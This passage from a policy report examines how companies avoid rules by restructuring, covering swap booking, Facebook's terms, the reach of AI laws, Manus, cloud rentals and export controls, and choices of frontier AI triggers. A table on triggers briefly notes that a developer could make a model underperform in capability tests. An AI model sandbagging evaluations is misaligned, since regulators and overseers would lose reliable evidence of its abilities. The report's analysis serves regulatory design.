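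Prices hardly changed even though the clients had lost the New York parent's promise to pay. Perhaps they expected the parent to rescue its affiliate anyway. They may also have had little choice, since JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank.

The banks said European trading platforms had been turning them away to avoid CFTC oversight, and that foreign clients had threatened to leave. These are good commercial reasons for escaping the American rules, but they aren't evidence of some other purpose. ISDA, the industry's trade body, argued in *Summer reading* (2015) that nothing had vanished, because dealers still had to report the trades and clearing houses handled about 75% of interest rate derivatives worldwide.

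*Designing Regulation for Mobile Financial Markets* (Beylin, 2020) found that swap trading between dealers in the United States fell by nearly half, while American customers' use of swaps increased. The banks' worldwide trading with other dealers stayed constant, so they had moved that part of the business abroad and kept serving their customers at home. Beylin concludes that companies can escape rules about their dealings with each other, such as those meant to limit risk to the financial system, more easily than rules that protect customers.

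*Unintended Consequences of the Global Derivatives Market Reform* (Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues, 2021) tracked the five banks' foreign subsidiaries from 2010 to 2019 and scored how far each host country had adopted similar reforms. The banks moved up to 60% of their activity abroad, particularly to countries with weaker rules. Citigroup moved the most, and the face value of interest rate swaps in its foreign subsidiaries rose by more than $15 trillion between early 2010 and the end of 2015. Face value is the sum used to calculate the payments, and it is far more than the money at risk. The shift had reversed only slightly by 2019, after other countries had caught up with the American rules.

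The CFTC responded slowly. In November 2013 it had moved against a different practice, in which banks arranged trades in America and booked them abroad, according to Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street bid on cross-border swaps quashed* (2013). Its staff then repeatedly postponed enforcement. Madigan's *100% not guaranteed* reported that, as banks removed their guarantees, CFTC staff questioned one bank for an hour about swaps between its London affiliate and some 20 foreign dealers. Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks* described a 2015 proposal by the chairman, Timothy Massad, to cover foreign affiliates even without a guarantee. The commission adopted this for collateral in 2016. It proposed a broader rule that October but never finalised it.

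In July 2020 the CFTC voted 3 to 2 for a rule that kept the guarantee test and added a new category, the "significant risk subsidiary" (Cleary Gottlieb, *CFTC Finalizes New Cross-Border Swap Rules, But How Much Has Changed?*, 2020). The category leaves out subsidiaries that the Federal Reserve already supervises as part of a bank holding company, so it missed most of the affiliates that had caused the trouble. One objection, in a statement on the CFTC's website, was that dealers could still book swaps abroad even if their staff worked in America and the American parent kept the risk.

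The Federal Reserve and the CFTC got different results because they chose different tests. Deutsche Bank could have escaped the Federal Reserve's new test only by shrinking its American subsidiaries or moving business into branches, while a bank could escape the CFTC's test by deleting a contract clause.

### Facebook's terms of service

Until 2018, every Facebook user outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation was due to take effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It covers data processing connected with a company's establishment in the EU, wherever the users live, and companies outside the EU that offer services to people there.

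Facebook risked owing European protections to people who had never been to Europe. It had 370 million users in Europe and 1.52 billion in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR* reported that Facebook rewrote its terms so that the 1.52 billion would have a contract with the American parent company. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, made the same change for non-Europeans on 8 May.

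Facebook said it applied the same privacy protections everywhere, and that the change avoided legal notices worded for EU law. But users outside Europe could no longer complain to the Irish regulator or sue in Irish courts. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at University College London, said Facebook would have more freedom with data such as browsing histories, which American law protects less. Facebook could also later withdraw its voluntary promise to apply the same protections everywhere.

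The new terms could not release Facebook from its duties to Europeans, because the regulation covers services offered to people in the EU regardless of which company signs the contract. The regulation may also cover the other users, because it applies to processing connected with the European establishment. If staff in Dublin still decided how to use Brazilian users' data, for example, those users could argue that the regulation protected them.

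### Where the AI laws reach

None of the AI laws considered here bases its coverage on which company signs the customer's contract, so an AI developer would gain little from copying Facebook.

| What the developer moves | EU AI Act | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters or place of incorporation | No escape; a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there | No escape by itself | Weakens the state's claim if the staff move too |
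| Training | No escape | Matters only if some of it was in New York | Weakens the state's claim, because training defines a developer |
| Contracting company | No escape | No escape | Probably no escape |
| Customers | Usually an escape | An escape only if no development or operation remains in the state | Probably an escape if the work also takes place elsewhere |

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Its recitals also expect the provider to respect EU copyright law even if it trained the model in a country where the copying was legal. This is aimed at the strategy of copying where it is legal, which Google used for its book scans.

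The act reaches further for AI systems than for the models inside them, covering foreign providers and users when the system's output "is used in the Union". If a Spanish employer hires a Brazilian firm to rank job applicants with software that runs in Brazil, the act applies to the firm because the employer uses the ranking in Spain. The relevant recital mentions only output that is "intended" for use in the EU, so a company whose output reached the EU by accident could argue that the act does not apply to it. The clause does not cover a general-purpose model sold only outside the EU, but it may cover the same developer's chatbot built on that model.

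Under the EU AI Act, a foreign provider must appoint an EU representative in writing before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it believes the provider is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. This is much lighter than the Federal Reserve's requirement for foreign banks, since a representative need not own the model or have any money to pay a fine. The Commission's main leverage over a foreign company is its power to restrict the model's sale in Europe.

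Location matters more when a developer uses a model only inside the company. Andrš and others argue for covering such models partly on the grounds that the company puts them to use in the EU. A developer with an office in Paris could therefore weaken the argument by giving access only to staff in San Francisco.

New York's RAISE Act, as quoted by Cooley, covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which leaves little room for a partial exit. Suppose a Texas company trains a model in Norway and offers it worldwide, including to a bank in Manhattan. It has deployed the model partly in New York. If it blocks every customer in the state but two of its researchers work on the model from a Brooklyn office, it has developed the model partly in New York. To avoid the act, it would have to remove its customers, its developers and any servers running the model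 from the state. Few companies selling to large businesses could afford to lose New York's banks and law firms.

California's position is harder to predict, because SB 53 doesn't say where it applies and the outcome depends on the courts' presumption against applying state law outside the state. The California Supreme Court considered that presumption in 2011, in a case about instructors who lived in other states and worked for Oracle, then a Californian company. It applied California's overtime law to the days they worked in California. But it refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to their overtime in other states, even though Oracle had made the decision about their pay largely in California.

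A court following that approach would ask which conduct SB 53 regulates and where it happened. A laboratory whose engineers in San Francisco start a training run on computers in Texas has probably initiated the training in California, so moving the computers alone is unlikely to help it avoid the law. If the engineers are in Texas too, California would have to rely on the duty to publish a report when deploying a model, and argue that offering the model to Californians is deployment in California. The developer would reply that it became a frontier developer through training that took place entirely outside California.

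The US Constitution probably wouldn't stop California from covering such a company if the legislature clearly chose to. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. Illinois courts also presume that a statute doesn't apply outside the state unless it says so, and they ask whether the events took place primarily and substantially in Illinois.

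### Leaving a market

Several companies have kept AI products out of Europe, usually for a few months. Google released its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July, after discussions with the Irish privacy regulator. Apple held back its AI features in June 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, and brought them to European iPhones the following spring. OpenAI launched Sora, its video generator, in December 2024 and released it in the EU in February 2025.

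In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its new multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2, which came out that September, gave no rights in those models to people living in the EU or companies based there.

These cases are weak evidence about frontier AI laws. The companies' disputes were mostly about privacy and competition law, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025. The cases do show that a developer can fairly easily withhold a product from one region.

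Leaving a market is usually a form of compliance. A company that sells nothing in Europe has given up the activity the European act regulates, much like a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a threshold. Europeans who can't use the product also don't need protection from its everyday faults, such as biased answers.

Withdrawing from the EU market does less to serve the act's other purpose, limiting systemic risk. If a model withheld from the EU helped somebody make a biological weapon, the outbreak could still reach Europe, and the AI Office would have no documents about the model. But the EU chose to regulate models on its own market, so it seems unfair to say that a company staying off that market is avoiding the act.

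A company that only appears to leave the EU may still count as a provider there. Meta refused to release some models in Europe, but its licence let people in the EU use products that companies elsewhere had built with them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company sells a product there containing the model, the seller becomes the model's provider. Meta's exclusion may not be clear enough, because it lets European customers use the models through other companies' products. In that case, Meta would be the provider.

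Few developers would leave Europe for good over the current rules. Suppose a company has $20 billion in worldwide revenue and earns a fifth of it in the EU (an invented share). Leaving would cost it $4 billion in sales a year, while the largest fine for a provider of general-purpose models would be $600 million. Delaying one new model by two months would cost far less, particularly if customers keep paying for the old one. This may be why most documented cases were delays.

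### If Congress displaced the state laws

The state laws now give a developer some reason to care which state it works in. A federal law that preempted them would remove that reason, since a company would have the same duties in Texas as in California. The national border and the border of the European market would still matter. So would South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, because it covers foreign companies whose AI affects people in Korea and requires some of them to appoint a local representative.

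The FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws with federal duties and classify developers by spending as well as revenue, so a laboratory would gain nothing by moving from San Francisco to Austin. If Congress instead displaced the state laws without adding duties of its own, a developer that stayed out of Europe could have almost no duties specific to frontier AI. Federal courts presume that acts of Congress apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so a bill that regulated training without mentioning models offered to Americans could leave a gap for companies that train abroad, whether on their own or rented computers.

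A temporary preemption, such as the three-year one in the June discussion draft, would give companies less reason to restructure in either direction. The draft would also have preempted only state laws on AI development, so states could have kept regulating how people use AI.

The administration has also turned to the courts. In a December 2025 executive order, it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Cooley advised companies in March 2026 to keep complying until Congress or a court acts.

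### Manus moves to Singapore

The company behind Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks, is the best-documented case of an AI company that moved to another country and still came under a law it seemed to have left behind. That law was China's national security review of foreign investment, not a frontier AI law.

Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* gives the chronology of Manus. The entrepreneur Xiao Hong and colleagues set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in 2022, and its engineers reportedly built the first version of Manus. A Singapore company followed in about 2023 and became the official developer. Manus launched in March 2025, raised $75 million that spring in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than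 $100 million in annual recurring revenue. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

Meta's purchase of Manus was, on paper, an American company buying a Singaporean one. China's National Development and Reform Commission nevertheless prohibited the deal on 27 April 2026 and told the parties to cancel it, according to *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (CGTN, 2026). *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes the announcement as a one-line statement. It gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal.

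Lawyers have had to infer the regulator's reasoning. Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China, and the decision referred to the Manus "project" rather than to shares in the Singapore company. Chambers infers that the regulator treated the early work in Beijing, the move and the sale as one continuous matter. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, calls the principle "substance over form" in *The Meta-Manus deal* and thinks the authorities saw the restructuring as an apparent attempt to evade Chinese regulation. Both accounts are plausible, but the decision does not confirm either.

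Manus also had ordinary reasons to move. Zhou notes that Chinese start-ups often set up abroad to reach foreign investors and to work under looser rules on exports and data. The company moved its headquarters about half a year before announcing the sale, and nothing in the public record shows that it already had a buyer in mind.

Undoing the deal took months. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. On 11 August, Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and would delete some of the data from the period when Meta owned it. By October, Manus was competing in China again, according to *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*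 (Yu, 2026).

China could enforce its order partly because Manus's executives and the buyer, Meta, still had ties to the country. Chambers cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China, though the commerce ministry said it knew nothing about this. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. California would have less leverage over a developer that moved its staff, computers and customers out of the state. Its Attorney General could sue, but would first have to persuade a court that SB 53 still applied.

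## Cloud providers and rented computing power

A laboratory can train a frontier model without owning any chips. It rents time on machines in another company's data centre, sends its code and data over the internet, and downloads the finished weights. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms rent out computers this way. The laboratory buys no hardware and ships nothing across a border, and the company that owns the chips may know very little about the model.

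Renting computing power does little to change a developer's duties under frontier AI laws, which don't depend on who owns the computers. It matters much more for rules about the chips themselves, and American export controls on China are the best-documented example. Those controls restrict access to powerful chips and don't regulate how carefully anyone trains a model, but they show how companies respond when a rule covers a machine's buyer but not its user.

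### From the chip maker to the user

Since 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The requirement also covers buyers outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is there, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Several companies may stand between the chip factory and the person who trains a model. The chip maker sells to a server manufacturer, which sells complete machines to a data-centre owner. The owner may lease them to a reseller, which divides up the capacity and rents it out. The customer that signs the rental contract may be a subsidiary or a shell company, and the engineers who use the machines may work for its parent in another country. Export licences depended on who received the chips, so until November 2026 the rules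 mostly did not cover anyone further down the chain than the data-centre owner.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. According to the Wall Street Journal, which uncovered the arrangement in November 2025, Nvidia supplied Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold the machines to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat then rented them to INF Tech. Although Inspur, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, owned about a third of Aivres, each shipment went to a company that could lawfully receive it.

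In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS said that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In 2009, customers could do nothing with rented computers that was nearly as worrying as training a frontier model, but BIS kept its position long after that had changed.

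Larger Chinese companies used the same gap. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia. The Financial Times's sources described a steady shift abroad after Washington tightened its controls in April 2025. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

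Tan points out that INF Tech's 2,300 rented chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. If each chip performs 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that speed, INF Tech would need about a year and a half to reach 10^26 operations, while Tencent's 15,000 rented chips would take less than three months.

How much computing power China rents abroad is uncertain because nobody publishes tenant lists. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented capacity abroad makes up 23% of China's computing power in 2026. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, rising to 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese.

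Renting computing power is different from smuggling chips, though the two can look alike from outside. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, which would be evasion if true. Tan describes the rentals as legal at the time.

### American attempts to cover the renter

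BIS keeps an Entity List of companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. Before it published the affiliates rule on 30 September 2025, BIS treated a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries as unlisted, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and keep buying. Under the rule, a company is restricted if one or more listed companies own at least 50% of it. Stakes held by different listed companies are added together, so stakes of 30% and 20% would be enough. A single listed company's 49% stake would fall below the threshold, though BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign.

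China responded to the rule, and partly to American tariffs, with broad restrictions on rare earth exports. The two governments then agreed to a one-year truce, and BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule would have done little about rentals anyway, because a restricted subsidiary could still rent chips it couldn't buy.

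BIS directly addressed the renting of computing power in an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Those already serving companies covered by the rule have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. A data centre that later takes on a Chinese tenant also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

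The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 B200s, reach it. INF Tech's cluster would have about seven times that much. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are networked so that they work as a unit, so an operator can't get under the threshold by splitting one cluster between two connected buildings.

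A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators, because BIS adds up capacity across linked facilities, not across everything one customer rents. But the threshold is so low that this would be useless for training a frontier model. A cluster at the limit would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a three-month run would need about 40 separate data centres of that size.

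The rule has other gaps. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of social media companies, so an operator must know whether a tenant is using the chips to rank videos or to train a language model. It also depends on where a company is headquartered. A developer that had really moved its headquarters and parent company to Singapore, as Manus did, might fall outside the rule even if most of its engineers had started in Beijing.

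Data centres inside the United States are a separate problem, because a sale between two companies there is not an export. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred to rent computing power outside the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the country. If the new rule makes chips in other countries hard to rent, those in the United States become more attractive.

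The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in Congress, would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection, where the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious security risk. It would restrict nothing until BIS issued regulations. American export law generally treats a company formed in Delaware as a US person regardless of who owns it, so the bill might not cover a Chinese company's American subsidiary until engineers in China logged in.

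The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Congress Docket. Senators David McCormick and Ron Wyden lead the Senate companion (FDD Action (2026) lists both bills). PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still showed the House bill in a Senate committee in August. Senator Jim Banks said in December that the annual defence bill included export-control legislation (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026), but it isn't clear whether this includes the remote-access text. Without a vote by early January, the bill lapses with the current Congress.

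### Banks and their customers' customers

Banks have had to check who is behind an account for much longer. Under customer due diligence rules, a bank must verify who its customer is, understand what the account is for, and watch for payments that don't fit. Since 2018, American banks have also had to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts, the people who ultimately own or control them. The rule covers anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it. If five people own 20% each, the bank has to identify only the person who runs the company.

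Resellers of computing power most resemble banks that make payments through other banks. A small foreign bank that needs to make dollar payments opens a correspondent account with an American bank and sends its customers' payments through that account. If a third bank uses the small bank's account in turn, which is called nesting, the American bank handles money for people it has never checked, on behalf of a bank it may never have heard of. Similarly, the owner of a data centre may have a contract only with a reseller, whose customer may also be a reseller.

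A US Senate investigation found in 2001 that high-risk foreign banks were using nested accounts to get into the American financial system, and that American banks had largely ignored the danger. Congress then barred American banks from holding accounts for shell banks, which have no physical office anywhere, and required closer checks on foreign correspondent banks. American banks must find out whether the riskiest of these serve other foreign banks.

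Those checks failed in some of the largest cases. HSBC's American bank did no due diligence on HSBC's own affiliates, including its Mexican bank, from 2006 to 2010. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank, and HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion in 2012. Danske Bank's Estonian branch moved about $160 billion through American banks for customers from Russia and elsewhere. Danske misled those banks when they asked about the branch's controls. It pleaded guilty in 2022 and paid about $2 billion. A check on an intermediary therefore depends on whether the intermediary answers honestly.

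Shell companies are a further weakness. In an experiment published in 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. In 2021 Congress required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

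The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized only about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That is discouraging, though the figure doesn't count the money that criminals kept out of banks because of anti-laundering checks. It is also a poor guide to how well checks on cloud customers would work, because only a few dozen customers in the world rent enough chips to train a frontier model, while banks have to find suspicious payments among billions of ordinary ones.

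### Record-keepers for regulators

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for giving cloud companies a similar role in AI regulation. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who both worked on the paper, had proposed identity checks for the largest customers in 2023. The paper starts from a weakness in frontier AI laws, which mostly rely on developers to report on themselves. A company that rents out computers has its own record of how they were used, and it has to keep much of that record to bill its customers.

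Heim and colleagues describe four roles for compute providers, their term for any firm that supplies large-scale computing. Providers can secure the models on their machines against theft and record how much computing each customer uses. They can also verify customers' identities and some of their claims, such as whether a run stayed below a legal threshold. In serious cases, they can refuse or cut off service. Heim and colleagues compare providers with banks and with airlines, which check passengers' identities and can deny them boarding.

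Without reading a customer's code, a cloud provider can see from billing records how many chips the customer used and for how long. It can probably also use basic data about the hardware to distinguish training from answering users' questions and to estimate the number of operations. It can't tell which data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless it has access to the code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, in which hardware could prove facts about a job without revealing its contents, will eventually close this gap.

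President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already adopted part of the idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to domestic customers at frontier scale, since a dangerous model could just as easily come from an American company.

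The order was revoked in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule, and little of this survived. The identity checks also rested on an earlier order from 2021, which remained in effect. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Mandatory reporting was probably not in force by then, since there would otherwise have been little reason to propose voluntary reports.

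California nearly enacted a domestic version in a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required operators of very large clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer meant to train one. SB 53 puts no such duty on cloud companies.

Cloud providers' duty to check their customers comes mainly from export control. The November rule requires them to find out who owns a foreign customer, but not to keep a running total of the computing power that customer uses for training. A regulator enforcing SB 53 would need that total.

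### One training run on two clouds

Suppose an American laboratory wants to train a model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations without anyone noticing. It rents 25,000 chips from provider P through a Singapore subsidiary and does half the training there. Then it copies the unfinished model to provider Q, where a Delaware subsidiary has rented another 25,000 chips, and finishes the training. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, as in the earlier counting example, each stage takes 93 days.

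Suppose also that the law requires a provider to report any customer that uses more than 10^26 operations for training. No current law does.

| | Provider P's records | Provider Q's records | Both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Singapore company | Delaware company | One parent, if both providers traced the owners |
| Dates | 5 January to 7 April | 12 April to 13 July | A gap of four days |
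| Chip time | 56 million chip-hours | 56 million chip-hours | 112 million chip-hours |
| Estimated operations | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Report due? | No | No | Yes |

If two subsidiaries of one company rented computing power from different providers and each stayed below the reporting threshold, neither provider would file a report, and neither would have made a mistake. To discover the split, a regulator would need records from both providers covering usage well below 10^26 operations, and a reliable way to match the two subsidiaries. If the providers had recorded only the name on each contract, the subsidiaries would look like unrelated companies in the combined records.

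The records still wouldn't prove that the two stages produced one model. The laboratory could claim to have trained two models with 8 × 10^25 operations each, both below California's threshold. Moving the unfinished model between clusters might transfer only a few terabytes, too little to stand out in a cloud company's daily traffic. Similar settings on both clusters and the four-day gap would suggest a single model, and the Attorney General could use them to demand the laboratory's own training logs.

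The laboratory planned and paid for both stages, so it would probably still have to file its reports with California. Splitting the training only makes a breach harder to detect, so it is evasion rather than avoidance. If two independent companies trained the two stages, as in the earlier example of companies A and B, the providers' records would show the handover, but the companies might not have broken California's law.

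Providers could detect this particular split by counting operations as if every chip ran at top speed. Each stage would then count as 2 × 10^26 operations, and both providers would have to report. The laboratory would need at least four providers to avoid being reported. The change would also produce many unnecessary reports, because it would more than double the estimate for every honest customer.

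### Privacy, cost and foreign providers

Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers do on their machines, partly to protect privacy, though Tan notes that they are technically able to. Heim and colleagues respond that an oversight scheme can use information providers already hold, such as chip-hours. This reasonably addresses concerns about personal privacy but is less convincing on business secrets. Google, Microsoft and Amazon compete with many of the laboratories that rent from them, and a laboratory may not want a competitor to classify its training runs, or a government database to reveal when its next model will be ready. Foreign customers have another concern, because American surveillance law already lets the government collect information about them from US cloud companies.

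The cost of checks relative to a customer's bill depends heavily on where the threshold is. At an invented price of $2.50 per chip-hour, each stage in the example would cost the laboratory about $140 million, and a $200,000 ownership investigation would add about 0.14%. For a customer renting 700 chips for a month, the bill would be about $1.3 million and the same investigation would add 16%. Rather than pay for such checks, providers might turn away small customers from countries they considered risky, as banks did. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, partly because large banks decided that some small foreign ones weren't worth the cost of checking. BIS would also have its own costs, and US government auditors have found it already stretched by checking hardware exports.

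Customers can also go to providers outside the scheme. Heim and colleagues accept that their proposal depends on many countries adopting it, since otherwise training would move to places with looser rules. The US can push foreign data centres to cooperate as long as they want American chips, and BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Tan warns that this could drive data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips. Chinese manufacturers don't yet have many chips to export, so this is more a risk for the next few years than for 2027. The November rule's future is also uncertain, because the truce with China expires on 10 January.

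Heim and colleagues' proposal is weakest where a laboratory owns its data centres, because no independent supplier keeps a record. Google and Meta train models on their own machines, and SpaceX's xAI has built some of the largest clusters in the world. Garcia Herrero puts self-built centres at 48% of working data-centre capacity in the United States, compared with 16% in Southeast Asia. Such a company could also try to avoid a rule about customers by saying it has none. Heim and colleagues would close this gap by applying the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself.

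That would produce records, but the people keeping them would work for the developer. HSBC's American bank had the same problem when its customer was another HSBC company. If a laboratory had its own data centres, a regulator that wanted outside evidence would have to get it from the companies that sold the laboratory its chips or electricity. Those companies' records would show how large the cluster was, but not how much of its computing power was used for any one model.

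## Choosing what triggers the rules

Most of the arrangements described so far work because a law depends on a fact that a company can easily change, such as whose computing counts towards a model or which company recorded the sales. A legislature can instead choose a fact that is harder to change. The table compares six possible triggers by the simplest way a company could avoid each one.

| Trigger | Example | Simplest way out | What the way out costs |
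|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a model | 10^26 operations in the state laws | Divide the training between two companies | Sole possession of a valuable model |
| Company revenue | $500 million in the state laws | Train in a joint venture that no owner controls | Slower decisions |
| Company spending on AI | $1 billion a year, in a 2025 proposal | Spread the spending among unrelated companies | Control of much of the research |
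| Tested capability | "High-impact capabilities" in the EU act | Restructuring doesn't help, but a developer could make a model underperform in tests | Little, if the tests are easy to fool |
| Use | Offering a companion chatbot in California | Let another company offer the service | The customers |
| Designation by a regulator | The European Commission's power over general-purpose models | Nothing reliable except leaving the market | The market |

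Capability tests and designation are the hardest triggers to avoid by restructuring, but a developer can't be sure before a training run whether either will apply to it. It can estimate its compute, revenue and spending in advance, so rules based on them are easier to comply with but also easier to avoid.

### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for moving the trigger from the model to the company. Dean Ball is a policy writer who joined the White House science office before the paper came out and now works at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They want frontier AI law to cover large developers as organisations, much as American law covers banks and insurers. They think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous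 after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately, but a bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal processes fail.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a model trigger is SB 1047, a California bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which the governor vetoed in 2024. No research had found that models above that threshold were especially dangerous, and most supporters meant it to roughly pick out the generation after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to rough proxies in general, but they think this one is getting worse. Like Caputo, they cite reasoning models as evidence. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in the month of the veto, almost certainly fell below the threshold but still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

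Counting operations is also difficult. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved copy, and it is unclear whether the repeated part counts twice. If a model goes on learning after its release, all the computing it ever uses might count as training compute. A covered model might also design a more efficient architecture, which the developer then uses to train a successor with fewer than 10^26 operations. Legislators could settle each of these points, but states might settle them differently, so that one covers a model that another doesn't. A developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose whichever interpretation kept it below. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing training logs, at considerable cost and with no matching gain in safety. Their claim about safety seems too strong, since an audit that uncovered an unreported frontier model would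 be useful.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models, each below the threshold, together as one capable system. It might also own a highly autonomous model without secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with it, which could be dangerous only in combination.

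A company-level rule also removes the need to decide when a developer has made a new model, which California's transparency report depends on. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and report especially risky decisions in between. The developer would then gain nothing by splitting one training programme into several models or calling a new model an update.

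Their sample trigger covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and would also consider counting only spending on computing, or combining spending with a model's compute. Including planned spending closes a gap in the state laws, which are based only on the previous year's revenue. A company formed in March 2027 with a $2 billion research budget for the year would have all the duties from its first month.

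### Dividing the spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate the objection that a developer could split its research budget among several new companies so that none spent $1 billion. They answer that American law already has ways to look past such divisions. Courts can hold owners liable for a sham company's debts and can pool the assets of bankrupt affiliates. Labour law can treat related businesses as one employer, and bank regulators apply tests of common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that only a few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt to divide one of them would be obvious.

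The second answer is better. A well-known laboratory that suddenly became four laboratories with the same executives would fool nobody. The legal doctrines are less reassuring. Most are exceptional remedies that courts apply after something has gone wrong, and banks kept their conduits off their balance sheets for years despite detailed consolidation rules. The sample wording also has no affiliate clause. A legislature would have to add that clause, because the wording, read literally, would miss four sister companies that each spent $600 million.

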